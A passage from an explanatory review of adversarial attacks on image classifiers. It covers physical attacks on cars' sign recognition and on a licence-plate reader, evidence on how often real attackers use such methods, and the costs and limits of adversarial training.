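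The same caution applies to ECLIPSE's AUC of 0.50, which shows only that one type of detector, using one kind of evidence, could not separate the images. Someone studying ECLIPSE's output might find another trace, just as Carlini and Wagner found ways past detectors that had seemed reliable.

So the trade-off in the 2018 paper is best read as a property of particular attacks and detectors. Its practical advice is sounder, because an attack that is robust in one test and undetected in another may not be both at once. A weaker version of the trade-off probably holds in general. As with extra camera views, adding a condition can never make the smallest working perturbation smaller, and usually makes it larger. How much larger depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, evading the activation detector took a 34% larger perturbation, which people still couldn't see, but on handwritten digits, evading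 the density test made the changes large enough that people could begin to see them.

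## Do fooling attacks work on deployed products, and does anyone use them?

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on models they had trained or downloaded. The main exceptions were attacks on services such as Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, which return the model's answer to whoever submits the image. In other products, the answer passes through more software before it has any effect, so a wrong answer may never reach the user.

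### Published attacks on four cars

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and shows them on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used other researchers' published attacks to try to hide signs from four such cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the US. Unlike the classifiers in the original sticker experiments, these systems have to find a sign in the scene before classifying it.

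Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. RP₂ extends the original sticker method to object detectors, and the other two are called SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time against the models used in the original papers, which had reported 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

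The researchers didn't know what networks the cars used, so they computed each attack on two surrogate networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They made stickers for stop signs and for 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign, one recognised only stop signs and two recognised only speed limits, for five functions in total. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions, driving past the sign three times for each. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

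All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid a sign and two hid it on all three drives.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The success rates in the original papers did not predict these results. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here. One version of RP₂ worked every time, although RP₂ had the lowest rate.

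The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The original papers mostly averaged over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted what the driver saw at the end of an approach. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of fooling an unknown network and the effect of the software around it.

Three drives are also too few to tell much about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 of their drives, which is good evidence that most of them rarely work under these conditions.

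In the test, the cars drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. The cars had much longer than usual to detect each sign, so the test may understate how well hiding attacks work in ordinary traffic.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands. The researchers tested one model from each of four brands and included the fifth only to keep the tested cars anonymous.

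### Why one glimpse of a sign can be enough

To see how the cars handle a sign after detecting it, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. The researchers call the longer memory "spatial memorization".

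This memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the car needs to detect it only once during the approach. It also makes a false sign easier to plant, because one wrong detection is enough.

Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to detect a sign, and the outcome of each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance has to work at all 20:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A false sign that the car accepts only 10% of the time at each chance has to work just once:

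1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An average over video frames would put these attacks at 90% and 10%, and so rank them the wrong way round.

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in their own measure of hiding attacks, but allow the success rate to vary with distance. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames, fᵢ, in which the attack hides the sign in each:

success = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n), with m = d / (v · t)

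Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection, so m is the number of chances. For false signs, the measure is one minus the probability of failing at every chance. If the success rate is the same at every distance, both formulas reduce to the ones in the example. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that detects signs from 30 metres and stores them in about 0.11 seconds would have twenty chances.

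The number of chances makes a large difference:

| Chances to detect the sign | Sign stays hidden (90% at each chance) | False sign appears (10% at each chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The parked-car experiment showed only that t is at most one second. Wang and colleagues therefore average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour and 30 metres, that range of t gives about two to 45 chances.

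They then applied the measure to printed signs they had tested outdoors on ordinary research models. Even with white-box access, FTE succeeded in 47.5% of frames but only 5.2% of approaches, because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. Across six models that the attacks had not been built on, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

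The measure had the opposite effect for false signs. In the white-box test, the version of SIB that creates false signs worked in only about a third as many frames as the version that hides real ones. But with memory taken into account, it succeeded in 87.6% of approaches, compared with 45.1% for hiding. When the attacks had to transfer, the rates were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding.

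Assuming the chances are independent probably exaggerates both effects. Neighbouring frames show the same print in the same light from nearly the same angle, so an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. If lighting alone determined whether an attack worked, and it worked in 90% of lighting conditions, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach 90% of the time, however many chances the car had to detect it.

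Memory also explains the results on the real cars less well than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it a potential major factor. None of the six attacks stopped the only car without memory from displaying the stop sign, and the only car that missed a sign has memory. A simpler explanation for most of the 28 failures is that the attacks didn't transfer to an unknown network. The researchers didn't try false signs on the cars, so their finding that these are easier comes from the calculation and the tests on research models.

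Still, the calculation shows that the software around a model can change which attack is more dangerous. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* had suggested taking a majority vote over video frames. A vote would reject a false sign that appears in 10% of frames, but it would also miss a real sign that an attack hides in 90% of them. A car that remembers the signs it detects would catch the real sign but also accept the false one. This matters because physical attacks tend to work in only some frames. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, which draws on a review of deployed systems at Microsoft, reports that in video the model's answer is close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. It suggests treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack.

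### A licence-plate reader with public weights

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, gave their attacker much better information, because they targeted a single open-source licence-plate reader, fast-alpr, whose weights anyone can download. Like the sign-recognition systems, it first finds the object and then reads it. To test whether someone with little money or expertise could fool it, the researchers kept the cost below $100 and had commercial AI coding assistants write all the software.

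The attack is a printed border around the plate that leaves every character visible. One version was meant to stop the plate reader from returning the correct number, and another to make it return a chosen number that differed from the real one in only two characters. The researchers photographed the car from many distances and angles in full sun, at dusk, and at night with and without a flash.

| Goal | All photographs | Best lighting |
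|---|---|---|
| Fewer correct readings | 49.2% fewer | 60.0% fewer (full sun) |
| Reader returns the chosen number | 13.8% | 17.8% (dusk) |

The percentages in the first row are relative to the reader's performance without the border. That performance was far from perfect because many photographs were taken from far away. If the reader would have read 50 out of 100 plates correctly without the border, a 60% reduction would leave 20. The best results for the two goals came from different lighting conditions.

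With a camera flash at night, the border backfired, and the number of correct readings rose by 35%. The flash made the reflective plate stand out, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border then helped the reader find it.

The researchers designed the borders for one plate on one car and don't claim that they would work on other plates, cars or plate readers. To avoid enabling harm, they chose not to test the borders on commercial systems, and they didn't test infrared cameras. A person looking at the photograph could still read the number and would probably notice the strange border. The study therefore shows what a cheap attack can do to a plate reader whose weights are known, but not how often it would work against cameras on real roads.

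### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers ran the tests on cars and licence plates as demonstrations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities asked what real attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

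*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. It says outsiders don't have such a system's gradients and can't query it, and it considers simple blind changes more practical. But its evidence about real attackers is the same 2023 paper, so it doesn't show that the finding still holds.

The finding is also narrower than the title suggests, because an attacker can search for weaknesses without gradients, as in the random-search attacks on image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises this objection for software that detects malicious files. Someone who found a file that had got past the classifier might not be able to tell whether the search that produced it had used gradients.

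The Microsoft review raises a different objection to the research on small perturbations. The reviewers had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against. The weaknesses they found were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model fails to reject an invalid image, the next model receives input it was not designed to handle.

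The review cites an experiment in which researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road. The network may have correctly recognized the image of a stop sign, and the error was treating it as a real sign. An attacker doesn't need gradients to do this, and a classifier that resists every small perturbation would still be vulnerable.

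### What should researchers assume about attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues propose a minimum standard for research that claims to be about security. Researchers who study a particular set of rules for the attacker, such as full access to the model and a limit on how much each pixel can change, should give at least one convincing example of a real-world situation where those rules apply. The example can be a rough outline and can involve a future threat, but they prefer situations that already exist.

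By this standard, the licence-plate study makes a stronger case than attacks on stop signs, because it is easier to knock a stop sign down. Some drivers have an obvious reason to avoid identification, and driving without a plate attracts attention. The study still lacks an example of an attacker who knows which plate reader the camera uses. Such an attacker is more plausible if the reader is free software than if it is a secret commercial model.

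Grosse and colleagues looked for evidence about access in their survey of practitioners. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with white-box methods, while 34.6% described one that was open to black-box evasion. The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
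| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any respondents reported a query limit in that range, but about 24% reported a higher limit or none, and an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works there. The best untargeted attacks since then need a median of fewer than 40 queries, so they may work on some systems with limits below 100.

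Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) also said that they adapt models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a closely related surrogate for the adapted one, so keeping the adapted model's weights secret may protect it less than it seems to.

These figures cover AI of all kinds, and few respondents worked with inputs as large as ImageNet photographs, so the shares for image classifiers could be quite different. They also describe which attacks would be possible, not which had happened.

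### When ordinary security is enough

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, accept that attacks are possible but doubt that most companies should respond by hardening their models. A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and those mistakes hurt the company every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

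They compare the expected cost of errors with and without hardening. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by hardening, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, their equations then favour hardening only if

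z < r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

If attacks and ordinary errors do equal harm, r is 1 and the condition becomes z < p · A. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, the limit is less than a thousandth of a point, so almost any loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit.

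But the costs are often far from equal. If each successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit at one attack in 100,000 rises to 0.94 points, nearly the same as for frequent attacks that each cost little. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a lender can recover money from an honest borrower but not from a criminal. Their recommendation against hardening therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much each one costs relative to an ordinary error, and few companies know either number.

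They suggest cheaper measures that make attacks less likely or less useful. A company can require a credit card to query the model, add rules written by people, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. The Microsoft review supports such measures. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, so the review recommends cutting off users who submit several suspicious inputs.

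Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to help estimate how common attacks are. If 3,000 checks find no attacks, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks. Auditing can therefore rule out frequent attacks with fairly few checks, but not rare, expensive ones.

They consider white-box evasion impractical because an attacker who has broken into a company far enough to copy its model usually has easier options. For instance, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of computing a perturbation for the scan. This argument doesn't apply to software like the licence-plate reader, whose weights are public, so an attacker doesn't have to break in to get them.

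It also fails for products that customers install on their own machines. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers took apart an antivirus program made by Cylance and found text that made its classifier accept malicious files. They consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in that case.

### Malicious attacks and missing reports

To see how often attackers use such methods, Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. They counted an attack as real only if it took place outside research and someone intended harm. Most of the eight did not qualify. In one, researchers printed a pattern designed to defeat face recognition when worn on a hat. In others, such as the antivirus case, researchers found a weakness and reported it to the company.

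The clearest malicious case involving images was in China, where a government tax system used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals stole photographs and used deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated images or videos of people, to imitate a live face in front of the camera. They obtained $77 million. This was a fooling attack under the broad definition, but the criminals did not need to hide a perturbation in an ordinary photograph. Raff and colleagues think in-person registration or an additional check, such as a fingerprint, would have prevented much of the fraud.

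Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real-world evasion attacks, although it found few AI security incidents overall. They suggest that incidents may be rare partly because so few systems give outsiders the access that attacks require. All this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so it can't show whether attackers have changed their methods since.

Attacks could be common even though few are reported. A successful attack on a classifier looks like an ordinary mistake in the records, and a company that recognises it may choose not to disclose it. If companies noticed one attack in ten and disclosed one in ten of those, 100 attacks would produce one public report. Grosse and colleagues tried to find out how likely practitioners were to notice an attack, but the answers weren't informative enough to use.

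The lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare in some settings than in others. The invoice fraud came to light after a large sum of money had gone missing, and investigators would probably look closely at a crash in which a car ignored a stop sign. If such attacks were common, some would probably have become public. A picture that slips past a content filter leaves no missing money or wreckage to investigate, so a lack of reports there is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

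Attacks are also getting easier to develop. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two techniques that the researchers regard as the study's main innovations, though the researchers still had to collect and label 300 photographs. People with no special training could eventually find it worthwhile to use attacks that aren't worth a specialist's effort today.

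Raff and colleagues accept this argument in the long run. If a company keeps improving its other security but leaves the model as it is, they expect the model to become the easiest way in. They see the greatest risk for governments, banks and companies that supply models to other businesses, because a successful attack on any of these could be worth a lot of effort.

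## How fragile are classifiers, and does hardening them help?

Whether to harden a model depends on how fragile it is, how much hardening helps and what hardening costs. "Fragile" can refer to at least three different error rates. In the definitions below, f(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, and y is the correct label:

ordinary error = share of images with f(x) ≠ y

error under random changes = average share of images with f(x + r) ≠ y, for random r

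worst-case error = share of images for which some δ within the budget gives f(x + δ) ≠ y

Robust accuracy is an estimate of one minus the worst-case error. The worst-case error is at least as high as the ordinary error, because the attacker may leave the image alone. It is also at least as high as the error under noise within the budget, because the attacker could choose the same changes. But it can be lower than the error under rotation or fog, which usually change the pixels by much more than the budget allows.

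The linear classifier from the first section shows how far apart these rates can be. If n equal contributions all have the same sign, they add up to n times one contribution, but with random signs they typically add up to only √n times. Here n is 150,528, so an attack shifts the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically does (1.18 compared with about 0.003).

In the earlier example, the attack overturned a lead of 75% to 25%, or about 1.1 in score, which is about 360 times the typical effect of the noise. For noise to typically shift the score that far, it would have to change every pixel value by almost three times the full brightness range. Someone could test this classifier on millions of noisy copies of the image without seeing an error, even though an adversarial example exists within the same budget.

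*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) argues that the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the worst case, is a poor measure of how likely accidental changes are to get an input misclassified. Suppose one image has a decision boundary at a distance of 1 in a single direction, and another has one at a distance of 2 in every direction. The first is easier to attack, but random noise of length 3 always takes the second across its boundary and, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost never takes the first across.

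Scher and Trügler draw many realistic changes to an input at random to estimate the probability that such a change alters the label. They tested this on small datasets, including one for predicting fog at an airport, and say the sampling suits only inputs with few dimensions. For images, they cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that networks that resist adversarial examples do not necessarily withstand natural changes.

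### What near-linear behaviour explains

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly, which lets small changes to the input add up. If they are right, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to, so one perturbation should work on many images. Later work on universal perturbations confirmed that one perturbation can do this.

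Their explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task well should end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should be partly aligned with another's. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits on a deep "maxout" network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a particular point. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%.

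When attacked directly with a budget of 0.25, the RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The deep network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. This supports the idea that linear behaviour makes networks confidently wrong. The finding did not lead to a practical defence because the researchers could not train deeper RBF networks to fit even the training data well.

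They also tested the idea that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out if several networks voted. An ensemble of twelve networks still mislabelled 91.1% of adversarial examples built against the whole group, and 87.9% of those built against just one member.

This explanation fits large ImageNet networks less well, because untargeted attacks often transfer between them even though the networks' gradients are almost perpendicular (see the section on transfer).

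Near-linearity also does not explain errors caused by a change of view. Rotating a photograph changes many pixel values a lot, but nothing makes these changes line up with the classifier's weights. If a rotation changed each value by 30 levels in unrelated directions, the linear classifier's score would typically shift by only about 0.05. The real shift would probably be larger because neighbouring pixels change together, but there is no reason to expect it to be close to the shift an attack causes.

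### Patterns that people do not use

Even where near-linearity does explain an attack, it leaves open why training makes a network sensitive to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are worth learning because they help to predict the correct label on new images. (Andrew Ilyas also led the 2018 study of attacks with limited queries.)

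They define a feature as any number f(x) that can be computed from an image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that averages 0.3 for the correct class is useful, but if an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. A feature that averages 0.9 and can fall by only 0.1 is robust.

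Ordinary training does not favor measurements that are hard to forge. Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats using two normally distributed measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses ear shape alone is wrong about 16% of the time, while one that uses texture alone is wrong less than once in a million. But an attacker who can move each measurement by 0.2 can give a dog the texture of a cat. The texture classifier is then almost always wrong, even though the difference it learned between dogs and cats is real.

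To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images that all appeared to have the wrong label. They chose a target class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an existing classifier assign the image to that class, and replaced the correct label with the target label. A slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They then tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

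| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained information about the target classes that also holds for ordinary images. The last row is more striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on what people see would learn to call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network instead got 43.7% right, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns.

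This account also predicts transfer, because networks trained on similar images should learn the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images with fixed targets. Ordinary adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

This account is compatible with errors when an image is rotated or the viewpoint changes, but it doesn't specifically predict or explain them. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes δ are allowed, so a feature can be robust to faint noise but not to rotation, or the reverse. The account therefore gives no reason to expect that hardening a classifier against one kind of change will protect it against the other.

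### Objections to the relabelling experiment

One objection is that some visible information might have leaked into the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this for the random-target version and found that leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. In the fixed-target version, the visible content points to the wrong class, so a classifier that relied on it would be less accurate.

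Preetum Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial example works this way. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. They seem to exploit errors in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful, non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. Their account fits Nakkiran's result, since a perturbation without useful features should not transfer.

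Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the patterns deserve to be called useful. They point out that an arbitrary mark can predict a label if it appears on the right training images, and argue that a truly useful feature should help under different ways of learning. They made one set of images containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and another containing mainly those used by an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways:

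- with labels, as usual
- by learning which altered copies come from the same picture (contrastive learning)
- by filling in hidden parts of a picture
- by removing noise from a picture

The last three methods do not use labels, so the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.79 for all four methods with the robust features, but was as low as 0.31 with the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with labels but only 0.074 with contrastive learning.

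Part of the disagreement is about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness by how well a feature predicts labels, and a faint texture can predict labels without helping a network fill in a missing patch. The relabelling experiment still stands, but the results of Li and colleagues show limits to how widely networks share these features.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. An attacker may therefore gain more from knowing how the target was trained than from knowing its architecture. Architecture made the clearest difference in the DUMB study, but that study could not compare training methods because all its classifiers were trained with labels.

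### Errors that need no pixel-level attack

Ilyas and colleagues also cite *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a 2019 paper by Logan Engstrom and others, which found that an attacker can fool convolutional networks by rotating and shifting a picture, without adjusting individual pixels. Expectation over transformation, by contrast, adds a perturbation meant to keep fooling the network when the view changes.

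Searching for such an attack is easy because only the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift vary. Trying every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts takes 775 images and no gradients. However, even a tiny shift counts as an enormous change under the usual budget for pixel changes. If a black shape on a white background moves by one pixel, values along its edge change by 255 levels, although a person would hardly notice.

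Networks also make such errors when nobody is trying to fool them. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that recognition systems trained on ImageNet lose 40–45% of their accuracy on these photographs. This measures average error, since each photograph shows whatever view the photographer chose. Someone who picked the worst view of each object would presumably cause more errors.

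### Training against the attack

The most widely studied way of hardening a classifier is adversarial training. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, give the standard objective:

min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. In practice, the two alternate. For each batch of 128 training images, Gonçalves and colleagues run ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and then update the weights once. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

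Adversarial training would teach the dog-and-cat classifier to ignore the texture, since an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can always reverse it. The classifier would then be wrong about 16% of the time on ordinary images and 21% of the time under attack. Before adversarial training, it was almost never wrong on ordinary images and almost always wrong under attack. The loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable in this example because the fragile feature was the more accurate one on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues note that this need not hold for all data, and describe a case where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one.

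Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on an equal mixture of ordinary examples and adversarial ones made with the single-step attack, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same strength instead, the error rate under the same attack was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so the network learns little from it.

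They saw the same pattern with images of pure noise. A digit classifier labeled 98.35% of them as some digit with a probability above 50%. Further training could reduce this to zero, but a single gradient step was still enough to change noise into an image that the classifier labeled as a digit.

In these early experiments, adversarial training even reduced the error on ordinary images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But handwritten digits are easy to classify, and the researchers tested the network with the same weak attack they had used in training. When the hardened network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

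### The best results and their cost

Results on photographs are much less favourable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 hardened classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of normally trained models. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all hardened models that Bunzel could compare with a normally trained model of exactly the same architecture.

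| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary accuracy | Best normally trained model | Average cost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

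Hardening works against the attacks it targets. Li and colleagues found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had almost zero robust accuracy at 4/255, half the budget in the first row. But the attacks still often succeed against hardened models. They change the answer for 21% of the images that the most robust model otherwise gets right on ImageNet, and for 40% on CIFAR-100.

The measured loss of accuracy from hardening depends on which models are compared. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best normally trained one, but the two have different designs. Comparing models with the same architecture isolates the effect of hardening better. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracy that each architecture reached with its original training method, not later, improved ones, so the real loss today may be higher than 8.5 points.

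Bunzel also gives a larger average accuracy loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, which includes models he could match only with a similar architecture. The baseline for the most robust of these is apparently 95.34%, which is the similar network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point average in the table excludes these approximate matches but covers only ten models.

Raff and colleagues derived a condition for when hardening is worthwhile. If a normal model is 83% accurate and loses 8.5 points of accuracy when hardened, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile only when more than about 10% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold drops to about one input in 9,000. Both thresholds are too low, because the condition assumes that a hardened model handles attacks as well as ordinary images.

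The average ordinary accuracy of the hardened ImageNet models on the leaderboard rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so it may not include the latest progress.

Newer methods don't necessarily set new records. Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module to ResNet-18 that learns to weaken misleading internal signals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the module raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. This is a fair gain for a small network, but the result is still far below the record of 75.28%, set by a much larger network.

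### What robust accuracy leaves out

The same module looks better against a weaker attack. Under projected gradient descent with 100 steps, it raised accuracy from 47.51% to 57.01%, a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 3 under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from making the gradient harder to follow, as with the preprocessing defences that only hid gradients. Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module to avoid this problem, and the gain under AutoAttack shows that some of the improvement is real.

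Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A mathematical proof could rule out adversarial examples near an image, but Scher and Trügler report that such proofs currently require strong assumptions and limits on which perturbations they cover.

The figure also applies to only one budget. The ImageNet record is for changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, while many of the attacks in earlier sections used 10 to 16. Hardening can stop helping at larger budgets, as it does for the dog-and-cat classifier. Ear shape is still a good guide at a budget of 0.2, but at a budget of 1 an attacker can erase the average difference between dogs and cats, and the hardened classifier can only guess.

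Different measures of perturbation size are not interchangeable either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a typical change of 2.3 levels per value. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation more than three times as large by the same measure. The model with 87.28% in the table was tested against a much weaker attack than the one with 75.28%, so its higher score does not mean that it is more robust.

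None of the four tests covers adversarial patches or rotations. The tests limit either how much each pixel value may change or the total length of the change, but a patch can replace a group of pixels completely, and a rotation can move an edge across the image. A network can learn to resist small changes everywhere without learning to ignore a patch. Bunzel also warns that results for damaged images or other changes in the data may differ from those under AutoAttack.

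### When hardening makes natural errors worse

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds. They begin with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. "Core" features determine the answer, while "spurious" ones merely tend to accompany it, as water tends to accompany ducks. For normally distributed data, the average loss under attack is

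loss = c₂σ² + ( c₁σ + ε · ‖θ‖ )²

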